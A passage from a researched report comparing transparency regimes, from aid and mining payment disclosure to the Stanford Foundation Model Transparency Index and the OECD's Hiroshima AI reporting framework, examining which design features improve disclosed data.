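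A July 2025 discussion draft from the House Financial Services Committee (2025) would repeal section 1504. A bill that a committee reported in March 2026 would instead repeal a neighbouring section on minerals from conflict zones (U.S. Congress, 2026).

The SEC may shrink the rule's coverage without action by Congress. Its proposal *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), published in May, would extend the lighter requirements for small companies to all but the largest, and it lists the payment rule among those it would amend. The law firm O'Melveny reports that the share of companies in the largest category would fall from 35% to 19%. If the SEC extended the small-company exemption from payment reporting in the same way, many more companies could stop reporting, though the biggest would probably still account for most of the money.

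Canada is trying to make its existing law work better. Its parliament has not amended the act since 2015, according to the Government of Canada's *Extractive Sector Transparency Measures Act*. Natural Resources Canada plans clearer guidance and an online portal where companies will submit reports and check their web links. The portal could finally put Canadian reports in one place if the department publishes them as downloadable data.

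## Which design features improved the data

Many organisations published better data after a regime changed its rules, but several changes usually came at once. Donors began publishing to IATI in 2011, the year Publish What You Fund first scored them. That November, most large donors promised at a conference in Busan, South Korea, to report to a common standard. Publish What You Fund then timed its 2016 index to coincide with the deadline for that promise. Nobody can say how much of the growth in aid data came from the standard, the scores, the promise or the deadline.

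The other regimes also introduced several features at once, which makes their separate effects hard to identify. EITI countries adopted a national group, fixed payment categories and reconciliation as a package. The payment laws introduced a legal duty, a common threshold and an annual deadline together, so Rauter's estimates measure the combined effect of all three. Dutch and British charities had to publish to IATI as a condition of their grants, but they also received training.

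The evidence for each feature can therefore be graded only roughly. It is strong where researchers compared organisations that had the feature with similar ones that did not, or where the records directly show the feature's effect. It is moderate where the same pattern recurs in several regimes, and weak where it rests on a few cases or on the opinions of people involved.

### Fields, formats and working systems

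A narrow field with a fixed definition, such as the amount of a payment in a stated currency, leaves a publisher little room to be vague. IATI's payment data became much better than its results data, but they also took less work to produce, so the wording of the fields may not explain the difference.

Corporate social responsibility (CSR) and sustainability reports, which describe companies' effects on workers, the environment and society, provide evidence from outside aid and mining. *Mandatory CSR and sustainability reporting* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2021) reviews the research on them. About half of the companies registered with the SEC gave only generic sustainability information in their filings. Many statements made under Britain's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 used stock phrases to comply with the letter of the law. Companies often respond to a new disclosure requirement by adding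 more generic text.

Christensen and colleagues think standards can limit stock phrases by prescribing in detail what companies must report, ideally as numbers. But a detailed standard fits fewer companies. Separate standards for each industry reduce that problem but make it harder to compare companies across industries.

A precise rule does not guarantee compliance. American listed companies must disclose environmental penalties that meet a clear threshold, yet one study found that 72% of the required disclosures were missing. The threshold did let the researchers identify what was missing. Some publishers also lack the information to answer a precise question. When American law required companies to report whether their products contained minerals from conflict zones in central Africa, 80% of more than 1,300 companies could not tell, because the information was held by others in their supply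 chains. Only 1% were certain that their products did not.

The evidence that narrow fields produce fuller and more comparable data is moderate. They do little to make the data true.

A machine-readable format makes data easier to check and combine. Publish What You Fund can automate most of its tests because donors all use one format, whereas the Natural Resource Governance Institute had to extract payment figures from PDFs. But no regime changed the format alone. IATI introduced its format and its fields together, and the United States combined a tagged format with a broader definition of a project. The evidence that format alone improves data or brings in users is weak.

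Publishers also have more reason to keep data accurate if they use the data in their own work. Companies record every transaction twice in their financial ledgers, so some errors show up as an imbalance. According to Christensen and colleagues, sustainability figures come from many separate measurement systems that companies set up ad hoc. They argue that reliable reporting would need internal controls like those for financial accounts, which could be costly for small companies.

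Aid data show a similar contrast. The Dutch charity Cordaid and Myanmar's government kept using IATI data that fed into their daily work. *Policy Hype Cycles in International Development*, a draft paper by Weaver that draws on more than 600 interviews, reports that more than 50 recipient countries had databases for tracking aid by 2010, but that officials later abandoned many of them or left them barely functioning. The evidence for this pattern is moderate, since it appears in both aid and company reporting. Drawing on systems already in use does not help if those systems are bad, as Guyana's unaudited mining records were.

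### Checking a report against another record

Liberia's first EITI report is direct evidence that a second record exposes errors and, in Liberia, a theft. It doesn't show how accurate data are when a regime has most of the other features but no second record. The US Toxics Release Inventory comes close to that case. Reporting is compulsory, the chemicals are on a list, and every factory reports in pounds.

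But a factory can estimate its releases instead of measuring them, for example by subtracting the amount of a chemical in its products from the amount it bought. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, considered this calculation, called a mass balance, as a way to check reported figures. A mass balance works badly when releases are a small share of what the factory handles. Suppose a factory buys 100,000 pounds of a solvent and its products contain 97,000 pounds, so it reports releasing 3,000. If both measurements could be off by 1%, the true release could be anywhere from about 1,000 to 5,000 pounds.

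*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported to the inventory with the concentrations of the same chemicals at government air monitors. The plants reported large falls in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar falls.

De Marchi and Hamilton also examined the first digits of the figures. In many sets of measurements that range from very small to very large, the share of numbers that begin with the digit d is close to log₁₀(1 + 1/d). Under this pattern, called Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Where higher first digits were steadily less common in the monitors' readings for a chemical, the researchers expected the same pattern in the plants' reports. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not show it, so de Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants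 were not accurately estimating their emissions of these two heavily regulated chemicals.

Neither test can prove that a particular plant falsified its reports. A monitor also picks up pollution from traffic and from factories too small to report, and odd first digits can come from rounding or a crude formula as easily as from deceit. The study is still good evidence that a legal duty to report and a fixed unit of measurement do not make figures accurate. It also strengthens the earlier suspicion that part of the well-known fall in reported toxic releases was not a real fall in pollution.

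Mistakes can also make a factory look worse than it is. Reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, found figures in the inventory that suggested flagrant misconduct and a serious danger to public health, but the figures turned out to be false. The false figures had been public on the Environmental Protection Agency's website without prompting any outcry or enforcement.

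According to the EPA's *TRI Data Quality*, the agency screens the reports for factories that enter the same quantities in several sections for more than two years, or that give significantly different data to its other programmes. This catches copying and slips, but is less likely to catch a factory that uses the same wrong estimate in all its reports.

There is strong evidence that comparing a record with a second, independent one reveals errors. There is much less evidence that people report more accurately because they expect a comparison.

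### Outside scoring and the temptation to serve the score

The Aid Transparency Index provides strong evidence that repeated outside scoring makes organisations publish more. Ten organisations added the names of payment recipients within months of a new test, and Honig and Weaver found that donors also responded on a transparency measure separate from the index.

From 2010, thousands of American manufacturing facilities had to report their greenhouse gas emissions. According to a study in Christensen and colleagues' review, facilities whose emissions had mostly been unknown cut them by 7.9%, apparently because managers could now see how they compared with similar facilities. Publish What You Fund's *Be part of the 2026 Aid Transparency Index* also promotes the Index to donors as a way to measure themselves against their peers.

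Feedback also gives organisations specific points to respond to. After Publish What You Fund reviewed British departments' aid transparency in 2025, the UK government published the recommendations with each department's response. One department had nonetheless become less transparent than in the baseline year.

Critics object that organisations end up working for the score itself, and there is plenty of evidence that they do. For example, some donors built ill-suited systems for the index. Publish What You Fund's *Impact of the Aid Transparency Index* (2013) describes a flurry of activity and phone calls as donors tried to improve their data in the last days before the deadline. Christensen and colleagues warn that scores push companies towards whatever earns points, which does harm if the points do not reflect what matters. Glennie and colleagues report that greater scrutiny may also affect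 aid itself, as one of several pressures that lead aid managers to fund fewer risky projects and pilots.

Publishing only to gain points does less harm when a test closely matches what users need. A finance ministry can still use the name of a payment's receiver if the donor published it only for points, but it learns nothing from an empty evaluation. Someone therefore has to read evaluations before awarding points, as Publish What You Fund does with its samples.

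Publish What You Fund used the same 39 indicators from 2013 to 2016, which made scores comparable over time but gave donors three years to learn the tests. Adding a few new tests to a stable core is a reasonable compromise. A separate measure that doesn't count toward the score, like the one Honig and Weaver built, also helps.

Weaver's proposed survey of recipient countries would make it harder for donors to score well on the index just by publishing tidy files, though they might resent losing points when recipients take little interest in the data.

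### Legal and funding conditions

When disclosure is a legal duty, companies can't choose to stay silent about bad news. In one study of a small group of energy and mining companies, sustainability reports failed to properly discuss 90% of significant bad events, such as major spills. The payment laws also extended coverage far beyond the EITI's members.

Christensen and colleagues also found that companies tend to change their behaviour when they have to report it. Three studies estimated that listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 10% to 18% after a 2013 British rule required them to publish the figures. After two Chinese stock exchanges required some companies to publish social responsibility reports, industrial pollution fell in cities with more of these companies, and the companies' profits fell too.

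The 2010 law that led to the payment rule also required American mine owners to include safety information in their SEC filings. That information was already on a government website, yet the mines became safer and less productive once it appeared in the filings. The gain came from putting the figures where investors and others would notice them, and perhaps from making executives sign documents that contained them.

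This evidence strongly supports the claims that a mandate widens coverage and that it can change behaviour. Most of the studies compare companies under a mandate with others outside it. Christensen and colleagues caution that governments seldom pass such rules without public pressure, which might have changed companies' behaviour anyway. They also caution that many of the rules covered one specific thing, such as emissions or injuries, so the results may not carry over to a duty to report on a broad subject.

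A lender or donor can instead make reporting a condition of its funding. *Do the Bretton Woods Institutions promote economic transparency?* examines whether governments that received loans from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank reported economic data to the World Bank more fully. Loans were associated with better reporting across developing countries, but a stricter method that matched borrowers with similar countries found a causal effect only in democracies. The study measures the effect of loans as a whole, so it cannot show whether a reporting condition would have the same effect. Together with the Dutch and British experience, it provides moderate evidence for funding conditions.

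Neither kind of condition makes reports accurate unless someone enforces it. Companies can pay for assurance, an independent check of a report's accuracy, and more of them did so after reporting became compulsory in China, Denmark, Malaysia and South Africa. But auditors may have little to check a sustainability report against, because many of its figures are subjective and have no market price or industry benchmark. In one experiment, auditors also tolerated larger errors in sustainability reports than in financial statements, which the researchers attributed partly to lower legal liability and a lack of guidance.

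Christensen and colleagues doubt that voluntary assurance is enough. They favour the system used for company accounts, in which private auditors check reports and a public regulator can punish false ones. They warn that financial reporting regulators may lack the scientific knowledge to judge other kinds of report. Their case rests largely on accounting research, and they acknowledge that more work is needed on how private and public checks interact.

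### Paying for users and for the checker

Data are of little use if nobody has the time or skill to analyse them, but the evidence on whether it helps to fund users is weak and rather discouraging. Weaver found that governments and other funders had pushed transparency on aid agencies largely without paying for it, and that advocates had greatly overestimated demand for the data. The advocates imagined a "superbureaucrat" with time to study the evidence and a "supercitizen" who would use it to hold officials to account. Many projects then built databases and trained people to use them, but the training did not lead to the expected use. People did not trust the data, were not in the habit of using them, or were reluctant to confront officials.

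Weaver admits that she once shared the advocates' optimism, and her paper covers only the aid movement. But her account fits the successes as well as the failures. Sierra Leone's finance ministry had a budget to complete, and Global Witness trained activists who were already looking for corruption. Funding is more likely to help people who already need the data for their work than to get other people interested in the data.

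The organisation that checks disclosures also needs funding. Many advocates of aid transparency depended on grants from foundations, which often plan in five-year cycles and then look for new causes. A grantee can also lose its main supporter when one programme officer leaves. One foundation officer told Weaver that the glory was in attaching the foundation's name to an exciting idea at the start. Donors' record scores in 2024 did not help Publish What You Fund find money for the next edition of its index.

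No one has measured what happens to donors' data when checking stops, because the index got new funding before it missed an edition. The data did tend to get worse between assessments, so a longer gap would probably have done more damage. The evidence for stable funding is therefore weak and indirect, but an index that closes cannot provide the benefits of scoring.

Each feature suggests a question to ask of any reporting regime:

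| Feature | Question | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, countable fields | Does each field ask for one thing, with the same definition for everyone? | Moderate for fuller, comparable data |
| Machine-readable format | Can software combine and test every publisher's reports? | Weak on its own, but it makes checking cheaper |
| Publication from working systems | Does the publisher use the same data in its own work? | Moderate |
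| A second record | Does an independent record exist, and does anyone compare it with the report? | Strong for finding errors, weak for preventing them |
| Repeated outside scoring with feedback | Does an outsider score every large publisher, explain the faults and come back? | Strong for fuller data, weak for wider use |
| Legal condition | What happens to an organisation that does not report, or reports falsely? | Strong for coverage and behaviour, weak for accuracy without enforcement |
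| Funding condition | Does an organisation lose money if it does not report? | Moderate |
| Money for users | Whose work requires the data, and do they have the time and skill to use them? | Weak and mixed |
| Stable funding for the checker | Who pays the checker, and for how many years? | Weak and indirect |

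## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: outside scoring of AI developers

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and partner universities have scored AI developers on disclosure, much as Publish What You Fund scores donors. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies use to build chatbots and other products. AI developers have no common reporting format like IATI's, so the researchers must search for the information or persuade companies to supply it.

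The index scores each developer on a single flagship model, using 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, worth one point each. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) divided the indicators into three groups. Thirty-two covered what goes into a model, such as training data, the workers who label it, computing power and energy. Thirty-three covered the model itself, including its size, abilities, risks and safeguards. The other 35 covered its use, from the rules for users to the industries it affects.

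### Three editions

For the October 2023 edition, the researchers followed a fixed procedure to search for public documents on ten developers. Two people scored each indicator separately, agreed 85% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. The researchers then sent the companies their scores and gave them two weeks to object. Eight of the ten contested scores, almost nine each on average, and gained an average of 1.25 points. A company could gain a point only by citing something already public, so the process corrected mistakes but led to no new disclosures.

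For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, released in May 2024, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the same 100 indicators but asked the companies to report on themselves. Of the 19 developers they contacted, 14 sent reports, each on a flagship model of its own choosing. The researchers scored the reports and discussed the results with the companies for several weeks. This time companies could earn points by disclosing new information, which they did for 16.6 indicators on average. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, and Writer, an American one, disclosed for the first time the carbon emissions from training their models.

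The third and latest edition came out in December 2025. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 developers, but only seven sent reports. The share that agreed to report fell from 74% to 30%, according to the results page of Stanford CRFM, the centre that runs the index (*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). One company replied that it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

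The researchers wrote the reports themselves for six developers they considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, xAI and China's DeepSeek. They also had an AI agent search for information on the same six. For the average company, the agent found more than the researchers on 13 indicators and less on eight, though people had to remove material that only looked relevant. The first edition relied entirely on manual searches, so it probably missed some public information too.

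Companies had a week to reply to their first scores in 2025, and many then exchanged emails or met with the researchers. Scores rose by 9.7 points on average during this stage.

### Why the average rose and then fell

These are the scores of all the developers in the 2025 edition. The averages include every developer in each edition.

| Developer | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
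| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| **Average** | **37** | **58** | **41** |

The average score rose 21 points between the first two editions, and new disclosures account for about 14 of them. The rest came from changes including a different set of companies, newer models, and the discovery of public information the first search had missed.

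An earlier score seems to have made little difference to how developers scored in 2024. The six developers that joined the index that year averaged 57.5, about one point less than the eight scored before. Companies apparently disclosed more because they were asked to fill in a report. But the newcomers had had months to read the indicators, so the first edition may have influenced them too.

The average score in the 2025 index fell by 17.2 points, and about two-thirds of the fall came from a change in which companies the researchers scored. Five developers that left the index had averaged 62.6, and losing them lowered the average by 2.6 points. Four newcomers averaged only 21.5, which lowered it by another 8.5. The average for the nine developers in both editions fell from 55.3 to 49.2, which accounts for the remaining 6.1 points. Stanford HAI's announcement of the results, *Transparency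 in AI is on the Decline* (2025), attributed the problem to the industry withholding key information, but that explains only part of the lower average.

The 6.1 points also partly reflect changes to the index itself, because the researchers had rewritten most of it. They introduced 55 new indicators, altered 36 and kept only nine unchanged. A vague description of a model's abilities could earn a point under the old rules, but a developer now has to list the abilities that it deliberately trained for in the final stages. Other indicators became easier. Developers now have to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data, and they can earn a point by explaining that another company, such as a cloud provider, holds the information.

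Harder indicators can't fully explain the score changes, since every company faced the same ones, yet IBM gained 31 points while Meta lost 29. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (word fragments), but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Meta had given both the type and number of chips it used, but in 2025 gave only the type.

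Lower participation mattered too. Developers that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points in 2025, and those that left the writing to the researchers averaged 25. Part of the gap comes from facts that only the companies knew. But the companies that wrote reports also did better on six indicators that anyone can check, such as whether a model's terms of use are public. They averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. Companies that declined to report therefore seem to have been less open in general.

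Some companies clearly did disclose less, but nine unchanged indicators are too few to show how much of the 6.1-point fall this explains.

### Where nearly all developers stay silent

Developers disclose least about what goes into their models and what happens after release. In 2025 they earned 15% of the available points for information on training data, 25% for usage data, 26% for computing power and 29% for who uses the models. Only IBM named the sources of the data it licenses, although journalists have reported many licensing deals. No developer gave detailed figures on how much people use its flagship model.

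Companies gave the researchers several reasons for not disclosing information. Disclosing training data can expose a company to copyright lawsuits. Google argued that exact computing figures could help competitors work out its methods. Some developers did not have the information, because a cloud provider or a customer held it. Others had it, but lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives all had to approve its release.

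IBM earned every point for the inputs to its model, so full disclosure is possible. But IBM estimated that its model cost $10 million to build, and Writer put the cost of its own at $7–8 million. Rivals have much less to gain from the details of a cheap model than from those of a leading one, so the largest developers have more to lose by disclosing and more reason not to.

The European Union's AI Act now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Wan and colleagues matched their indicators to the official template, so the next edition of the index could show whether a law leads to disclosure that scoring has not produced.

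### What system cards leave out

Developers often publish a system card with a new model, describing the model's tests and safeguards. The practice began voluntarily, and companies have largely decided for themselves what to include, so the contents can change from one model to the next. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 explained how reviewers and automated systems found people who misused the model, and when the company would warn or ban them. The card for o3, a later model, included much less about enforcement.

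Companies are also more willing to publish results that help sell a model than evidence of risk that could help someone sue them. In 2025, 12 of the 13 developers published tests of what their models could do, but only four published the results of risk tests when they released the model.

Even published test results can be hard to interpret. If a test's questions also appear in the training data, a model may score well by repeating answers from that data. No developer disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Only IBM published the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat its risk tests.

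Six developers, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and design. Wan and colleagues conclude that the documents developers usually publish are inadequate. A long system card can still omit this information because no common standard requires it.

### Compared with the aid index

| | Aid Transparency Index | Foundation Model Transparency Index |
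|---|---|---|
| Main source | Donors' IATI files, in one format | Companies' written answers, or public documents that researchers find |
| Scoring | Automated tests on 33 of 35 indicators, with staff checks | Two researchers judge every indicator |
| Feedback | Private first score, then a few months to improve the data | Private first score, then one week to reply and further discussion |
| Typical gain during feedback | About 6 points | 1.25 points in 2023 (companies that objected), 9.7 in 2025 |
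| Frequency | Recently every two years | After 7 months, then 19 months |
| Money and independence | Donors pay fees from 2026 | Stanford centre with industry partners, including Google and IBM |

The AI index is slower and more expensive to produce because there is no common data standard. The 2025 edition took a year and required 1,300 judgements, each made by two people. It scored the models that were companies' flagships in May, and the results came out in December. Anthropic has had a different flagship in each edition, so a score can soon describe an old model.

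In 2025 the researchers gave companies an example of a good answer for each indicator, and the answers became more uniform. This is a small step towards a reporting standard, but it helps only with companies that fill in the form.

Publish What You Fund usually changes its tests gradually, whereas the Stanford team changed 91 indicators at once. The old indicators had become outdated, but the change made it much harder to tell whether companies had become less open. Scoring the same companies once on both sets would have taken more work, but it would have separated the effect of the new indicators from changes in the companies' openness.

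Like Publish What You Fund, the Stanford team has ties to organisations that it scores. Stanford's partnership with IBM, the top scorer in 2025, could raise suspicions, and one of the index's lead researchers took a job at Google that October. The team disclosed both facts and stated that neither had affected the results. It had finalised the scores before he started at Google, and a colleague reviewed his work. The researchers also publish every company's report, so outsiders can check whether IBM's answers justified its score.

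### Who cares about the score

Honig and Weaver found that scoring changed donors' behaviour mainly through staff who shared professional norms and had enough independence to act on them. AI research has a comparable professional norm, its tradition of publishing methods. But Wan and colleagues link the decline in disclosure to AI's change from a research discipline into a commercial market. Staff who favour openness may no longer decide what is published when lawyers and executives must approve each disclosure.

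Leaders of AI companies still say they support transparency. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as wanting to be "extremely transparent". Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that "the public deserves to know what is going on". Yet both companies scored zero on transparency about computing power in 2025.

Customers may be a more reliable source of pressure. Some developers told the researchers in 2024 that they took part because customers had asked about the transparency of their products. In 2025 the four developers that sold mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, while the seven that served both businesses and consumers averaged 30. A business that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and safeguards. But Amazon, which also sells mainly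 to businesses, scored only 39.

Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest developers want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, and all scored between 31 and 46.

The evidence that the index has affected the largest developers is weak. The six companies that appeared in every edition all raised their scores in 2024, but OpenAI gained only one point, and all six scores fell in 2025. Nobody has tested the index's effect with a separate measure of openness, as Honig and Weaver did for donors.

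Bommasani and colleagues cite the closest evidence, Lauren Kogen's 2022 study of a ranking of 26 technology companies on privacy and free expression. Kogen reviewed the ranking organization's internal documents, interviewed people at companies and campaign groups, and concluded that the ranking clearly had an influence. Her study shows that technology companies can respond to scores, but not that they will disclose information they regard as a competitive advantage.

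### Disclosure without checks, openness without safety

The index gives points for disclosures without checking whether they are true. In 2024 the average score for information about data workers rose from 17% to 50%, largely because three developers stated that they used no outside workers. The average for the other 11 was 36%. The researchers say they count only explicit public statements, so anyone can read the same statements and score them again. This protects companies from biased scoring, but false statements can go undetected because the index, unlike the EITI, has no second record to check them against.

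A high score does not mean that a model is safe either. The researchers acknowledged in 2023 that transparency is not the same as responsibility and that companies can use it to deflect scrutiny. They argue that transparency helps when outside experts, auditors and affected communities use the information.

The index weights all indicators equally, so a developer gets the same credit for publishing a log of changes to its model as for publishing its risk tests. Anthropic and OpenAI scored 46 and 35 overall in 2025, but each earned 60% of the points for risks and 80% of those for safeguards built into the model. These parts of the index are a better guide to safety disclosure than the total.

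In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) ask whom AI disclosures are for and which decisions they should inform. Both have ties to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit with its own disclosure recommendations. They cite Anthropic's reports on misuse of its models, which are meant to help governments, security teams and other developers stop similar threats. The index gives credit for publication, so a report that nobody uses can earn as many points as one that helps to stop an attack.

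The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, scores companies' safety practices directly. Its AI Safety Index, which began in 2024, uses a panel of experts to give companies letter grades on matters such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. No company received an overall grade above C+ in 2025. These grades are closer to what most people want to know, but they depend more on the judges' opinions, and the panel still relies heavily on what companies publish. Scoring has not stopped companies from weakening their practices. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), an American radio report, described a third-party review that found leading developers had quietly retreated from some safety protocols.

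## The Hiroshima reporting framework: a voluntary questionnaire for AI developers

The G7 governments have set up a reporting system that depends entirely on companies writing their own reports, whereas the Stanford researchers had to write some of the reports themselves. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the system through a standard, voluntary questionnaire on how organisations manage the risks of AI.

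### From a code of conduct to 39 questions

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. That December, the G7's digital ministers adopted a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The code lists eleven voluntary actions, which include finding and reducing risks, reporting publicly on systems and helping people recognise AI-generated content. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, ministers promised to find a way to monitor whether organisations followed the code, and the G7 gave the job to the OECD.

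The OECD tested a draft with 20 organisations from ten countries between July and September 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The OECD launched the final version on 7 February 2025.

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* contains 39 questions in seven sections. In the two sections on risk, organisations describe how they classify risks, test models before release and protect model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model). Two more sections cover public documentation and internal governance, including what organisations do after an incident. The last three cover labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and projects that benefit society.

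Only one of the 39 questions has a yes-or-no answer. The others have a text box, and some have several parts. One covers whether the organisation uses metrics to evaluate risks, whether a range of people can report vulnerabilities to it, and whether it rewards them for doing so. An organisation can fill in the box while answering only one part.

The OECD publishes the answers in full. Under the rules in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but not whether the answers are true. Organisations attest to that themselves, and the OECD says that listing an organisation neither endorses it nor certifies that it follows the code. The OECD can remove an organisation that fails to report every year, gives false information or acts inconsistently with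 its report, but it would usually have to learn of a false answer from someone else.

### Two answers to the same question

One question in the risk management section reads: "How do testing measures inform actions to address identified risks?" Anthropic and OpenAI both answered it on 15 April 2025.

In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the whole answer is one sentence referring readers to the Transparency Hub on the company's website. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers in five paragraphs. OpenAI wrote that it scores models on the most serious risks before release, and that the results affect how it tunes a model and whether it releases the model. Problems testers find often lead to retraining or new safeguards in the product. After release, the company monitors use and feeds important findings into later versions.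 Staff record the results and rank the necessary actions by effect and feasibility.

OpenAI's answer is much more informative, but it gives no example of a test result that delayed or changed a model. Most developers that test their models could truthfully write something similar. A reader therefore cannot tell from the two reports which company responds better to bad test results. Anthropic might respond more strictly, and OpenAI might simply have spent longer on the form.

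Both companies answered yes when asked whether they use incident reports to help identify risks. The yes-or-no format makes their answers comparable, but a company that reads news stories about its competitors' failures and one that investigates every report it receives could both truthfully answer yes.

OpenAI gave more detail elsewhere, reporting that it worked with more than 100 outside testers before releasing GPT-4o. The testers came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. Anthropic again referred readers to its website. Most of its report consists of such references, but it answered a few questions directly. For example, it explained that all new staff learn about its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework.

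The links also make it hard to track a company's disclosures over time. Anthropic's answer on bias links to a web page with "the latest information", so the page changes when the company releases a new model while the report stays the same. Someone who wants to know what Anthropic disclosed in April 2025 would need an old copy of the page. The links to evaluations in USAID's IATI files had the same weakness.

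### Who reported in the first round

Thirteen companies had committed to take part when the OECD launched the framework, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. Twelve filed reports in April 2025, and Amazon filed at the end of October. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19 reports, and by the end of the year there were 25. Nine came from Japan, whose government had started the process, and seven from the United States.

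The respondents included Microsoft and Google, several Japanese telecoms companies, a Korean preparatory school and three firms with fewer than ten employees. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

Five of the 13 leading developers in Stanford's 2025 index filed a report: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meta, xAI and Mistral did not, and neither did any Chinese developer. But IBM, which had the highest score in the index, did not file either, so a missing report is weak evidence of how open a company is. Readers therefore have no good reason to assume the worst about companies that don't file, which the economists' model requires them to do.

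In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) examined the first 24 reports for Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. They found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped design the framework had filed a report. The eligibility rules also excluded organisations from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

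### What the reports contained

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises its September 2025 analysis of the first 20 reports. Larger technology companies paid more attention to society-wide risks and described more advanced ways of evaluating them. Developers of very capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Companies that serve consumers tended to publish system cards, while those that sell to businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Larger companies were testing watermarks and other ways of tracing AI-generated content, but few organisations had adopted them.

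These findings are based on what organisations wrote about themselves. Large companies have more staff to write and describe policies, so the difference between large and small companies may partly reflect the quality of their paperwork. The OECD acknowledged that the variety of organisations sometimes limited comparisons. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, attributed the wide variance between the reports partly to the unstructured form and noted how often companies cited EU legislation as an influence on their approach.

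Bogen and colleagues measured some of this variance. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Anthropic's was 10 pages, Google's 28, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60. Thirteen organisations described organisation-wide practices, one focused on particular models, and ten did some of both. Eight wrote mainly as AI developers and six mainly as users of other companies' systems. A third of the reports relied heavily on links. Few organisations separated what they already did from what they planned or were trying out, and few gave figures such as error rates.

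They also found that the developers under the most public scrutiny, which had the most to report, often gave less detail than others and relied on documents they had already published. This was partly because many of the questions only ask whether an organisation does something. Companies could answer the privacy question by confirming that they had a privacy policy. Google, Microsoft and Amazon give money to Brookings, and one of the researchers has since joined Amazon's cloud business. If these ties affected the criticism of large developers, they probably softened it.

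### Whom companies write for

Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants, most of them Japanese companies and four of them American. They described the results in a post on the OECD's website that has the same main title as the Brookings study, *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. The companies had five audiences in mind:

| Audience | What companies hoped to gain |
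|---|---|
| International bodies such as the OECD | Visibility and a reputation for following international norms |
| Governments and regulators | Trust, and influence over future rules |
| Business customers and partners | Clear contracts and agreement on who is responsible for which risks |
| The public, including students looking for jobs | An ethical image |
| Their own employees | A shared understanding of the company's AI policies |

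A business customer deciding whether to build on a model wants test results and known limitations, whereas a student choosing an employer probably wants a short account in plain language. The form does not specify a reader, so each company chose its own, which helps explain why the answers vary so much. The researchers proposed that every organisation name its intended audience.

Many companies said that preparing the report was as valuable as publishing it, because legal, technical and management staff had to agree on terms and on who was responsible for what. This is useful, although companies that had made the effort to file were likely to speak well of the process. A company could also get most of this benefit from an internal document.

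Paula Goldman, who oversees the ethical use of technology at the software company Salesforce, gave another motive in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (2026). She argued that countries' differing definitions of risk and transparency were creating a patchwork of rules, and that companies needed a common language. Salesforce sells to businesses, and business customers' questions about their suppliers also seem to be one of the stronger pressures for disclosure in the Stanford index.

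The intended readers may not know the reports exist. Bogen and colleagues surveyed 110 people who work on AI, and about half had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so awareness among ordinary business customers is probably lower.

### Version 2.0

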